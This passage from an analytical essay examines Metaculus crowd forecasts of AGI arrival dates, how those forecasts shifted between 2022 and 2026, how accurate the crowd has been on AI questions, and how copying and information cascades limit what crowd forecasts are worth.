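| October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | September 2026 – November 2029 |

The Decoder reported the two dates from about 2022 and 2023. The crowd's median date of January 2026 then passed without the question resolving. The copy of the Metaculus page that shows 1,675 forecasters has no date, but that total fits 2025.

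The general AI date has a less tidy history.

| When | General AI median | Quartiles |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2039 | |
| Before October 2025 (1,499 forecasters) | 4 April 2030 | October 2026 – April 2038 |
| Mid-October 2025 | October 2033 | |
| Late October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 – June 2045 |
| October 2026 | 8 November 2030 | March 2028 – October 2036 |
| 6 December 2026 | 15 April 2030 | |

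The crowd's median date for AGI moved from 2039 to April 2030, then to a date more than three years later, and then back to 2030. A person who copied the date each time would have reversed their view twice. Someone who compares only 2039 with 2030 would miss these reversals and could conclude that the crowd has steadily brought AGI forward.

Some of the smaller moves are probably noise. Over two or three weeks in October 2025, the weak AGI date moved two months later while the general AI date moved about four months earlier. It is hard to think of news that would delay the easier milestone and speed up the harder one. More likely, different people happened to forecast the two questions.

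Over the following year, the weak AGI date moved only six weeks earlier, while the general AI date moved more than two and a half years earlier. The gap between them shrank from about five years and eight months to three years and two months. The weak AGI date may have moved less because it depends heavily on when someone chooses to run the Atari test, and faster progress in AI does little to change that.

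### What the median hides

The chance that AGI arrives by a fixed deadline is easier to interpret than the median, because the event stays the same from one forecast to the next. Readers can estimate it from the quartiles by assuming that the probability rises evenly between them.

By October 2026, Metaculus showed a median date of 8 November 2030 for general AI, meaning the crowd gave it a 50% chance of arriving by then. In late October 2025, the crowd had given it a 25% chance by 13 October 2028 and a 50% chance by June 2033. Since 8 November 2030 is about 44% of the way between those two dates, adding 44% of the 25-point difference to 25% gives a chance of about 36%. The chance of general AI by 8 November 2030 had therefore risen from about 36% to 50%. The same method can estimate the chance for other deadlines.

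| General AI by | Forecast in October 2025 | Forecast in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2028 | 26% | 32% |
| 8 November 2030 | 36% | 50% |
| Mid-June 2033 | 50% | 61% |
| Mid-October 2036 | 57% | 75% |

When the median fell by two and a half years, forecasters had mostly become less confident in a long delay. The chance of AGI by the end of 2028 rose by only six points, while the chance that it would arrive after October 2036 fell from 43% to 25%. The lower quartile moved earlier by about seven months and the upper quartile by almost nine years. This change matters much more to someone planning a thirty-year career than to someone deciding what to do next year.

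A forecast also moves as time passes, even if the forecaster's opinion doesn't change. Each year without AGI rules out some of the early dates, so the chance of AGI by a fixed deadline falls and the median moves later. In the simplest case, where a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in any given year, the median is always about six and a half years away, so the date moves a year later every year.

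If the October 2025 forecasters had learned nothing over the next twelve months except that AGI hadn't arrived, their 36% chance by November 2030 should have dropped to about 30%. This assumes they had spread the first 25% evenly over the three years to October 2028. So the news of that year had to raise the forecast to 50% from about 30%, rather than from 36%.

The effect is bigger between the two forecasts with a median of April 2030. The earlier one gave general AI a 25% chance of arriving by 10 October 2026. Removing the dates that had passed by 6 December 2026, and leaving the rest of the forecast unchanged, would move its median to about mid-2034. Instead, the crowd's median was back at April 2030, so the crowd had seen enough progress in the meantime to offset a delay of about four years, even though the two headline dates are the same.

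Forecasters don't always remove probability from dates that have passed. In October 2026, a quarter of the probability in the weak AGI forecast was still on such dates. A reader who is sure that no existing system qualifies should remove that quarter, which moves the median to about October 2028, thirteen months later than the published date.

### Predictable updating

A forecaster who expects to raise a probability over the next year should usually raise it now. More precisely, today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone who gives AGI a 36% chance by 2030 but is sure they will say 50% in a year already has a reason to say 50%.

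In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, accused other forecasters of failing this test, saying they kept updating slowly in directions he had foreseen years before. He wondered whether a Metaculus prediction of what its AGI forecast would be in three years might be saner than the current forecast.

Other forecasters replied that the rule applies only to the average, so a forecast can still make long runs in one direction. Suppose someone gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning an election. Since the candidate is the favourite, most news will probably be good for them. Two times out of three, the next news raises the chance to 63%, and otherwise it lowers the chance to 54%. The average is still 60%, so the forecaster is consistent, even though most of the updates are increases.

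When a question has a deadline, such as whether AGI will arrive by 2030, the probability tends to slip a little on most days because there is no breakthrough, while a rare surprise can raise it a lot. Hindsight also makes forecasts look more predictable than they were. Once people know the outcome, even a good forecaster's record can look like slow, steady movement towards it.

Some people accepted this mathematics but still saw a run of moves in one direction as evidence that Metaculus forecasters were updating too slowly. One participant in the discussion guessed that such a run was about twice as likely if they were than if they were updating correctly. With that ratio, someone who had thought the two equally likely would end up about 67% confident that the forecasters were too slow. The ratio was admittedly made up, but it gives the argument about the right weight.

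In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied the same reasoning to worries about AI. He observed that when a model such as GPT-4 comes out, many people who weren't worried before become much more worried. That makes sense if the model is better than they expected. But people who already expect impressive AI, and know that seeing it will frighten them, should be worried in advance.

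Carlsmith's argument limits how much change a consistent person can expect. The chance that a probability will grow by a factor of x can be at most 1 in x. For instance, someone who puts an AI catastrophe at 1% can think there is at most a 10% chance that they will later put it at 10%. If that chance were higher, the average of their possible future probabilities would exceed 1%, even if the probability fell to zero in every other case.

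The same limit applies to the general AI question. Going from 36% to 50% is an increase by a factor of about 1.4, so a consistent forecaster in October 2025 could have put the chance of a rise at least that large as high as 72%. The rise is therefore no evidence that the crowd was inconsistent. A single move would have to be much larger, such as a jump from 5% to 50%, to be evidence of inconsistency.

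Over the longer record, the forecast has moved in both directions. The undated forecast with a median of April 2030 gave general AI about a 52% chance of arriving by 8 November 2030. That chance fell to 36% in October 2025 and returned to 50% a year later. This doesn't look like slow updating either, because forecasters who were merely slow would have kept moving in the same direction.

A reversal like this could mean that the forecast moves too much. If a forecaster is consistent, the squared changes in their probability p should add up, on average, to the fall in p(1 − p), a measure of uncertainty that is 0.25 when p is 50% and zero when the outcome is certain. The crowd's two changes give 0.16² + 0.14², or about 0.045, but p(1 − p) was about 0.25 both before and after them, so the crowd had become no more certain. One question can't show that the crowd overreacts, because the rule holds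 only as an average over many cases. The community prediction also combines the views of a changing group, so it can swing back and forth even if every member is consistent.

There was also plenty of real news, such as METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. If AI repeatedly turns out better than people had reason to expect, good forecasters will repeatedly bring their dates forward. But this justifies the revisions less each time, because after several surprises in the same direction, a forecaster should start to suspect that their expected rate of progress is too low and raise it before the next surprise.

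The latest move suggests that the crowd can respond quickly. Between October and 6 December 2026, the general AI median moved from November 2030 to April 2030. During that period, the AI Futures Project published its 2027 forecast for automated AI researchers, dated 10 November. By December, Metaculus listed it among the key factors pointing to an earlier date. The timing doesn't prove that the forecast caused the move, but at least some of the crowd's evidence about AGI was another group's forecast.

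## How accurate the crowd has been on AI

The Metaculus crowd has done better than blind guessing on AI questions, but worse than on most other subjects. Nearly all the evidence comes from questions that resolved within a year or two, and the detailed studies date from 2021 to 2023. Since then, AI has advanced faster than most forecasters expected.

### How the scores work

For yes/no questions, most studies use the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. If 80% was the right probability, they average 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, and picking probabilities at random averages 0.33.

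A forecaster who correctly gives events a probability p has an average Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for events with a 10% chance and 0.25 for coin flips. So even a perfect judge of probabilities scores poorly on questions that are close to even, and the score depends partly on how hard the questions were.

Questions about a date or a quantity need a different score. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) treats such a forecast as a long series of yes/no forecasts, one for each possible cut-off, and averages their Brier scores. Suppose a question asks when an AI will pass some test, and a forecaster gives a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 40% by the end of 2028, 80% by the end of 2029 and 100% by the end of 2030. If an AI passes in 2029, the four Brier scores are 0.01, 0.16, 0.04 and 0, which average about 0.05. Someone who thought the four years equally likely would average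 about 0.09.

The full formula uses every point in the range instead of four. Metaculus rescales each question's range to run from 0 to 1, and the score is

CRPS = ∫₀¹ (F(x) − 1{outcome ≤ x})² dx,

where F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at or below x, and the second term is 1 if it is and 0 if not.

Because of the rescaling, a good CRPS can correspond to a large error in years. The general AI question's range is about 179 years. On a linear scale, a forecaster who was certain of a date and missed by 15 years would score 15/179, or about 0.08. That is better than the crowd's average on AI questions, even though a 15-year error would ruin most plans.

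### An early count

In July 2021 the forecaster Charles Dillon examined 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus. For each, Dillon used the community prediction from a quarter of the way through the question's life, so that late forecasts, made when the answer was nearly obvious, wouldn't inflate the crowd's accuracy.

Of the 64 questions, 41 were about whether some development would happen by a deadline less than a year away. The crowd's Brier score on these was 0.203. Its probabilities implied that about 17 of the developments would happen, and 11 did. If the questions were independent, a well-calibrated crowd would see 11 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. But a slow year for AI can make several answers No at once, so Dillon considered this weak evidence that the crowd expected progress too soon.

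A forecaster who knew nothing about AI could have matched that score. About 70% of yes/no questions on the main site resolve No, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. Giving each of the 41 developments a 30% chance would have scored about 0.197, slightly better than the crowd.

Another 16 questions asked for a number, such as how many papers on a topic would appear. Eight results pointed to faster progress than the crowd expected and eight to slower, so there was no overall bias. But the forecasters were far too sure of their numbers. Only two of the 16 results fell between the crowd's quartiles, where about half should have. If the questions were independent, a well-calibrated crowd would do that badly about 0.2% of the time. In one case, a surge in demand from bitcoin miners pushed the price of graphics chips far outside the expected range.

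The remaining seven questions asked for a date, as the AGI questions do. Six resolved earlier than the crowd's median, but this is weak evidence about the crowd's accuracy, because questions that resolve early enter the record first. Dillon therefore added the date questions that were still open, which brought the total to 41. The crowd had given five of the 41 at least a 75% chance of resolving by the time he checked, but only two had, and a third arguably should have. Other misses came from developments that looked feasible but that nobody had attempted, which is also a problem for the AGI questions.

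### The dispute over "near chance"

In March 2023 an independent analyst pointed out that Metaculus's track-record page listed a Brier score of 0.237 for the community prediction on yes/no questions about AI, close to the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Across all subjects, the community prediction scored 0.126. In the analyst's data, 36.5% of the AI questions had resolved Yes. Someone who knew that share in advance and forecast it for every question would have scored 0.232.

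Metaculus replied in May with a larger sample, drawn from all its AI-related categories. The sample covered 64 yes/no questions, with forecasts from 2,052 people, and 88 questions about dates or quantities, with forecasts from 1,114 people.

| Forecast | Brier score, 64 yes/no questions | CRPS, 88 continuous questions |
|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction (weighted by past results) | 0.182 | 0.103 |
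| No knowledge (always 50%, or all values equally likely) | 0.25 | 0.172 |

Metaculus concluded that its forecasts gave "a clear and useful insight into the future" of AI, and that their score of 0.207 was much better than chance. Others considered that score slightly better than 0.237 and still much worse than the site's average.

They disagreed mainly about what to compare it with. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average about 0.207 if every question had a 29% or 71% chance of resolving Yes. Metaculus suspected that AI questions are harder than most, in which case a skilled crowd might score no better. It also simulated each question resolving Yes with exactly the probability the crowd had given it, and the crowd still scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

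Someone who wants to know what will happen has reason to be less impressed. By the same formula, the site-wide score of 0.126 is typical of correct forecasts around 15% or 85%. A 29% forecast leaves a reader much less sure what to prepare for, even if no one could make a better one.

The simulation also doesn't show whether the crowd did better than chance. Metaculus argued that if the data can't rule out perfect calibration, nobody can conclude that the crowd was near chance. But a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and know nothing about the individual questions. If 36.5% of events happen, a forecaster who always says 36.5% is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.232.

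Comparing forecasts on the same questions is a better test. The weighted Metaculus Prediction, which used forecasts from the same people, did better than the community prediction, scoring 0.182. The forecasters therefore collectively knew more than their median showed, and at least some of the uncertainty in the community prediction was avoidable. Retiring the weighted version may have reduced Metaculus's accuracy more on yes/no questions about AI than on ordinary ones.

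The evidence from the 88 continuous questions is stronger. When Metaculus resampled them to see how much luck could matter, the crowd did as badly as the no-knowledge forecast less than 0.1% of the time. The plain community prediction also beat the weighted one on these questions. That is mildly reassuring about the AGI date, which is a community prediction on a continuous question. But the no-knowledge forecast treats all values as equally likely, so anyone who can rule out the extreme ends of a range will usually beat it.

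Under a logarithmic score, the weighted forecast did worse still. One of the reply's authors explained that the crowd had been overconfident on its worst continuous AI questions, and that the weighting added to this overconfidence by pushing forecasts further from the middle. A logarithmic score can fall without limit when forecasters give almost no probability to what happens, whereas the worst possible CRPS is 1. The overconfidence fits Dillon's finding that the crowd's ranges were too narrow.

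### The AI progress tournament

Open Philanthropy, the foundation that later gave Metaculus its core funding, commissioned a set of AI questions in 2019 with prize money for good forecasts. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved clearly. Prieto (2023) scored the weighted Metaculus Prediction on those 69 in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, using the prediction at the time each question closed.

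The tournament forecasts had an average logarithmic score of 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all continuous questions on the site. Higher scores are better, and a score of zero is no better than treating all values in the range as equally likely. About 70% of the tournament forecasts scored above zero. Prieto concluded that Metaculus had only narrowly beaten chance, despite the prizes.

Metaculus's research scientist objected to both comparisons. Many of the tournament questions closed more than a year before they resolved, while most Metaculus questions stay open until the answer is nearly known. Scores at closing time therefore measure real forecasting on those tournament questions, but something close to reporting the answer on most Metaculus questions. The 70% figure is also less damning than it seems, because even a perfect forecaster can often lose to an ignorant one. Two dice have 11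 possible totals, so a forecaster who treats the totals as equally likely gives each a 1 in 11 chance. A perfect forecaster gives lower chances to 2, 3, 4, 10, 11 and 12, and so scores worse when one of those totals comes up, which happens on a third of all rolls.

Prieto found no overall bias towards fast or slow progress across the 69 questions, but errors in opposite directions had roughly cancelled out. The forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI models, and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. They may also have slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, though that could be chance.

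Prieto doubted that all of these measures had much to do with AI. One group of questions was about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, most of which run scientific simulations, and some of the fastest had no graphics chips. The number of papers in a six-month period may depend mostly on conference deadlines. If those questions are poor measures, the benchmark errors deserve more attention than the overall lack of bias.

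An earlier, smaller set of questions suggests that the choice of forecasters mattered. In late 2019 and early 2020, a group of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts answered 11 continuous questions that have since resolved. Their average score was 1.766, well above the tournament's average of 0.701, though their questions may have been easier. In the tournament, between 25 and 100 people forecast each question, and having more forecasters made no measurable difference.

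### How accuracy changes with distance

For AGI, accuracy years ahead matters much more than accuracy a week before a question resolves. The analyst who started the "near chance" dispute also compared Brier scores at different lengths of time before resolution.

| Time before resolution | All subjects, community | AI, community | AI, weighted | Number of AI questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 0.092 | 0.198 | 0.128 | 46 |
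| 1 month | 0.112 | 0.205 | 0.142 | 40 |
| 6 months | 0.127 | 0.240 | 0.119 | 21 |
| 1 year | 0.145 | 0.254 | 0.107 | 13 |
| 3 years | 0.133 | 0.292 | 0.007 | 1 |

A year ahead, the crowd's forecasts on AI were about as good as always saying 50%, but this is based on 13 questions. If one event that the crowd had put at 20% had gone the other way, the average score would have changed by almost 0.05. The rows also cover different questions, since only those that stayed open for a year can appear in the one-year row. Questions that stay open longer are more likely to resolve No, which should make low scores easier to get.

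The weighted forecast showed no such decline. This agrees with Prieto, who also used the weighted version and found accuracy no worse on questions resolving about two years after closing than on those resolving within one year. There are too few yes/no AI questions to show that weighting stops accuracy from falling as the time to resolution grows. For the community prediction, which is what Metaculus now publishes, the evidence is discouraging at one year, and there is almost none beyond that.

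### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

No published score seems to exist for the AI questions that Metaculus settled in 2025 and 2026, the years that matter most for judging the present crowd. The crowd's January 2026 date for weak AGI was wrong, but that is little evidence on its own, because a 50% forecast should fail about half the time. For recent years, the evidence has to come from other groups' results.

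One of these groups resembles people who follow the Metaculus date. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people who answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, about a year before the results. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines that beat human workers at every task by 2030. Benjamin Todd, the writer who used Metaculus as one of five sources, published a second review in October 2026. It compares forecasts by AI researchers, superforecasters, company leaders and Todd with 18 months of actual progress. Many of those forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which Todd joined in August 2025.

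| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard maths problems | 40% by end of 2025 (AI Digest median) | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, real software faults | 88% by end of 2025 (AI Digest median) | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% by end of 2025 (AI Digest median) | 82% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, programming contests | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
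| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion by end of 2025 (AI Digest median) | $30.4 billion |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd expected less progress on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 than the AI Digest group had expected by the end of 2025, despite forecasting months later and being more optimistic than most of the panel. In this case the self-selected enthusiasts in the AI Digest group were right and the panel was not. The Metaculus crowd's unusual interest in AI is therefore a weak reason by itself to dismiss its forecasts.

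Todd gave two reasons for forecasting too little progress. First, progress had sped up after 2024, and Todd assumed a pace about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. Second, Todd misjudged how benchmark scores rise. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as large an improvement as going from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who adds two points a year to a score of 10% will quickly fall behind.

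In Todd's ranking, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI researchers underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and a reader who assumed that what they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done well. Progress ran at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress co-written by Eli Lifland that many readers had considered extreme.

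The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem on the level of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Todd says AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

Although forecasters expected some AI developments too late, most were right that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Epoch AI found that the AI Digest group overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did. A 2016 survey also holds up well. Katja Grace asked 352 AI scientists when machines would reach various milestones, and Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, credited them with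 predicting the AI revolution.

These results are more direct evidence against superforecasters and expert panels than against Metaculus, because neither review scored Metaculus forecasts. The six forecasts in the table that were too low may also reflect only one or two independent mistakes, because if AI speeds up for one reason, forecasts of maths scores, programming scores and revenue can all be too low.

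### AI forecasters and ordinary questions

Over the same period, AI systems became about as good as the best people at forecasting in general. De Neufville reported that a bot was leading the summer Metaculus Cup on 20 August 2026, with people in second and third place. The contest ended in September with an AI winning the cup for the first time and another in second place, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

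Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters, chosen for their results on the site, with the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported that the professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that luck could easily explain. In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by an average of 20 points per question.

For yes/no questions, the gap is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two teams' probabilities for the actual outcome. A gap of 20 points means that the bots typically gave about 41% to an outcome the professionals gave 50%. If the gap were 0.26 points, the bots would typically have given that outcome 49.9%.

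The tie doesn't rule out a human lead. In the spring round, the professionals won by 1.25 points on 99 shared questions, and Metaculus calculated that the true gap was plausibly between almost 5 points in their favour and about 2 points in the bots' favour. In the summer, four professionals also finished above every individual bot. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points, so a large crowd can do much worse than its best members. Metaculus doesn't select or weight forecasters by skill when it calculates the AGI date, though a few weak human forecasters may do less damage than hundreds of weak bots.

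Other tests point the same way. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI models and superforecasters were about level on the institute's own benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputed this, though the company sells forecasts by superforecasters and so has a stake in the answer. It also objected that the questions in Metaculus's contests are all short-term, which limits what anyone can conclude from the results. The same limit applies to results for human forecasters. Typical questions in the spring round were how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March.

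Alexander calls AI progress a "forecasting anomaly" because methods that work elsewhere seem to fail there. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. If the September solution stands, that forecast gets a Brier score of 0.90, close to the worst possible. One such miss would be excusable, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, but Alexander notes that these forecasters have underestimated AI every year. The same people and programs do well on car deliveries and elections, so their success on ordinary questions is poor evidence that they can forecast AI.

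### From settled questions to one open question

The crowd's general record supports some trust. Metaculus gives the community prediction an average peer score of 14.8, and the crowd has ranked in the site's top ten over every two-year period since 2016. A peer score compares a forecast with everyone else's on the same question, so hard questions don't distort it. A score of 14.8 means giving the actual outcome roughly 16% more probability than the other forecasters typically did, for example about 58% where they gave 50%. The crowd is therefore a better guide than a randomly chosen Metaculus user, and there is no obvious reason to expect otherwise on AGI.

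The crowd's record so far doesn't show whether it is accurate enough for a date years away. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, argued that excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. On short questions, forecasters soon learn when they were wrong and can correct their habits. On the general AI question, they have had no final result to learn from since 2020, and they earn almost no points for careful updating. Metaculus cautioned that a good record across AI questions doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast on any particular one.

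The AI Digest survey provides the most direct evidence on this. Epoch AI compared people who expected human-level machines by 2030 with people who expected them later. Over one year, the two groups were about equally accurate. The group with later dates did slightly better, but the difference was well within what chance would produce. If people with very different timelines can forecast the next year equally well, accuracy over a year can't show whose timeline is right.

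This happens because people can agree about benchmarks and disagree about what they mean. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, has argued for timelines of several decades, while Lifland's were much shorter. According to Epoch AI, a crucial disagreement between them is over how much benchmark progress reflects progress towards human-level AI. A forecaster like Erdil could predict every benchmark score correctly for years and still be either right or wrong about AGI.

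The number of settled questions also overstates the evidence, because the errors on them are correlated. If the errors on 64 questions had an average correlation of only 0.1, they would amount to about nine independent observations (64 / 7.3), by the usual formula n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of questions and ρ is the average correlation. The true correlation is unknown, but a crowd that looks well calibrated over 64 questions from a steady period may have shown only that it can forecast AI when the pace of progress doesn't change. Much of the disagreement over AGI dates is about whether that pace will change.

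The general AI question also combines several kinds of forecast, and forecasters' accuracy has differed between them. Its exam and programming tests are benchmarks, on which forecasters have mostly underestimated the speed of progress. The model car and the long Turing test depend on someone building the system and arranging the demonstration. In Dillon's sample, some forecasts of that kind failed because nobody attempted the task. Forecasting exam scores accurately would do little to help someone predict when a robotics company will assemble the model car.

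Even the arrival of AGI would be only modest evidence of the crowd's accuracy. Suppose a sceptic gives AGI a 20% chance by April 2030, while the crowd gives it 50%. If AGI arrives by then, someone who had trusted the two equally should be about 71% confident that the crowd's forecast was better, because the crowd gave the event two and a half times as much probability. Since AGI will arrive only once, it would provide much less evidence than a dozen independent questions with similar gaps.

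The recent record is a weak reason to move the crowd's date earlier, because the direction of the bias has changed with the period and the type of question. Dillon found forecasters slightly too optimistic about AI developments in 2021, Prieto found them too pessimistic about benchmarks and too optimistic about computing power, and Todd found nearly everyone's forecasts too slow in 2025 and 2026. The Metaculus crowd's own forecast for weak AGI was, if anything, too early. The record better supports widening the range. If the crowd's October 2026 quartiles for general AI, March 2028 and October 2036, are as overconfident as its numeric forecasts were in 2021, the chance that AGI falls outside them is well above the stated 50%.

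## What copying does to the information in a forecast

A crowd can forecast better than its members because people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. If forecasters copy each other, they share mistakes that don't cancel, so a date from 1,900 of them may hold little more information than a handful of independent forecasts.

### Why averaging works

*Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* recounts the best-known example of an accurate crowd estimate, in which Francis Galton collected nearly 800 guesses of a slaughtered ox's weight at a farmers' fair. The median guess was within 1% of the true weight. Some people guessed too high and others too low, each for their own reasons, so their errors largely balanced out. Metaculus gives the same explanation for the accuracy of its community prediction, "provided the whole group is not biased in the same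 way".

A short calculation shows how much that condition matters. Suppose n people forecast a date, and each person's error has variance σ² (the average squared error, if the errors average zero). Any two people's errors have correlation ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

The error of the average forecast is the sum of the n errors divided by n. The variance of that sum contains n terms of σ², one for each person, and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each person paired with each other person. Dividing by n² gives

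variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

As more people join, (1 − ρ)/n shrinks towards zero but ρ stays the same, so the crowd's error variance can never fall below ρσ².

With 1,900 forecasters and ρ = 0.3, the average forecast is as accurate as the average of about 3.3 independent forecasts, which is 1,900 / (1 + 1,899 × 0.3). The table shows other values, assuming each forecast is typically off by ten years.

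| Correlation between errors | Independent forecasters that 1,900 are worth | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,900 | 0.2 years |
| 0.01 | 95 | 1.0 years |
| 0.1 | 10 | 3.2 years |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 5.5 years |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 7.1 years |

The 0.3 is an illustration, because nobody has measured the correlation on the AGI questions. The formula is for a plain average, but Metaculus publishes a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. That weighting would reduce 1,900 independent forecasters to the equivalent of about 170, but at a correlation of 0.3 the 1,900 would still be equivalent to 3.3 independent forecasters.

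A correlation of that size doesn't require much copying. Suppose everyone makes an independent estimate with error variance σ², then moves it 40% of the way towards the date in one widely read report, which has an independent error with the same variance. Each forecast then has a variance of 0.4²σ² + 0.6²σ², or 0.52σ². The 0.16σ² that comes from the report is common to all the forecasts, so the correlation between any two is 0.16/0.52, or about 0.31.

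In this example, copying from the report makes each forecaster more accurate but the crowd much less accurate. A forecaster's typical error falls from 10 years to about 7, because averaging two estimates is better than relying on one. The crowd's typical error rises from about three months to four years, because all 1,900 forecasts now include 40% of the report's error.

The crowd also looks more certain than before. A shared error moves all the forecasts together without changing how far apart they are. In the example, the typical spread between forecasters shrinks from ten years to six, so a reader who judged the crowd by its agreement would trust it more even though it had become less accurate.

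Metaculus could estimate ρ, the correlation between forecasters' errors, from questions that have resolved. For a large crowd, the squared error of the average forecast divided by the average squared error of individual forecasts is close to ρ. If individuals' squared errors averaged 100 and the crowd's averaged 30, the correlation would be about 0.3. Metaculus would need many questions for this, because it couldn't tell from a single question whether the crowd shares a bias or was unlucky.

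For the AGI questions, Metaculus could hide the community prediction from a random half of new forecasters and compare the two groups' dates. Users can already hide it in their settings, but people who choose to do so probably differ from those who don't.

### How a run of copying begins

In an *information cascade*, people copy earlier choices, so later choices add no new evidence. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how one can start even when everyone reasons sensibly.

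In their model, people decide one at a time whether to adopt something that costs ½ and is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0. Each person gets a private hint about its value that is right with probability p, somewhat above ½. They can see what everyone before them chose, but not the hints behind those choices.

1. The first person follows their hint.
2. The second person can work out the first person's hint from that choice. If the two hints agree, the second person makes the same choice. If they disagree, the hints cancel out and the second person flips a coin.
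3. If the first two people both adopted, the third adopts too, even with an unfavourable hint. The first person certainly had a favourable hint and the second probably did, which together outweigh one hint against.
4. The fourth person knows that the third would have adopted whatever their hint was, so the third choice tells them nothing. They are in the same position as the third person and also adopt, as does everyone after them.

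If the first two people choose differently, their choices cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first. The same can happen with each later pair, but the chance that no cascade has started after ten people is at most about 0.1%.

After two people, a cascade towards the right choice has started with probability p(1 + p)/2 and one towards the wrong choice with probability (1 − p)(2 − p)/2. In a long line, the chance of ending in the wrong cascade is

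(1 − p)(2 − p) / [2(1 − p + p²)].

If each hint is right 60% of the time, the thousandth person in the line chooses correctly about 63% of the time, barely more often than someone who had only their own hint. If that person could see 101 of the hints and followed the majority, they would be right about 98% of the time. But after the first few people, everyone copies the choices before them, so their own hints don't reach anyone else.

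The third person made the best choice available to them, but people further back would have learned something if the third person had followed their own hint. Bikhchandani and colleagues compared this with a line in which people can see each other's hints. There, even someone who goes along with the majority adds a hint that people behind them can use, and enough hints against the majority's choice will eventually change what people choose.

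A cascade is also fragile because it rests on so few hints, so a little new public information can reverse the behaviour of the whole line. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of the later theory, lists the same problems of poorly combined information, inaccurate decisions and sudden reversals.

### Cascades in the laboratory

The economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory in an experiment published in 1997. The Noisy Channel's *an information cascade* (2010) describes the set-up. An urn contains three marbles and is equally likely to hold two red and one blue or two blue and one red. Students come up in turn, draw a marble, look at it privately, put it back and announce a guess about the majority colour.

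Suppose the first two students guess red and the third draws a blue marble. If the first two followed their own draws, the evidence is two reds and a blue, which makes a red majority twice as likely as a blue one. The third student should therefore guess red, and the class never learns about the blue marble. Anderson and Holt saw cascades in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the draws made one possible, and some of those cascades settled on the wrong colour.

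Later work suggests that people are less consistent than the theory assumes. Some students may simply have counted the guesses for each colour. When Anderson and Holt used urns where counting gave the wrong answer, up to half the guesses were wrong. In later experiments with more people guessing in turn, cascades often broke because somebody trusted their own draw over the majority, which gave the group a chance to correct itself.

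Metaculus forecasters also reveal more than the students did, because they enter probabilities instead of choosing a colour. After two red guesses, the chance of a red majority is 80%, and a student who then draws a blue marble would lower their estimate to 67%. Anyone who heard "67%" could work out that the student had drawn blue. If people know how others reach their numbers, a complete cascade can't form.

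People who see a forecast on one of the AGI questions usually can't tell what it is based on. A forecast of 2030 might reflect months of research or a glance at the community prediction, and the two look identical in the data. Metaculus encourages forecasters to explain their reasoning in the comments, and its weekly comment ranking gives votes for having changed someone's mind as much weight as ordinary upvotes. But forecasters don't have to give a reason.

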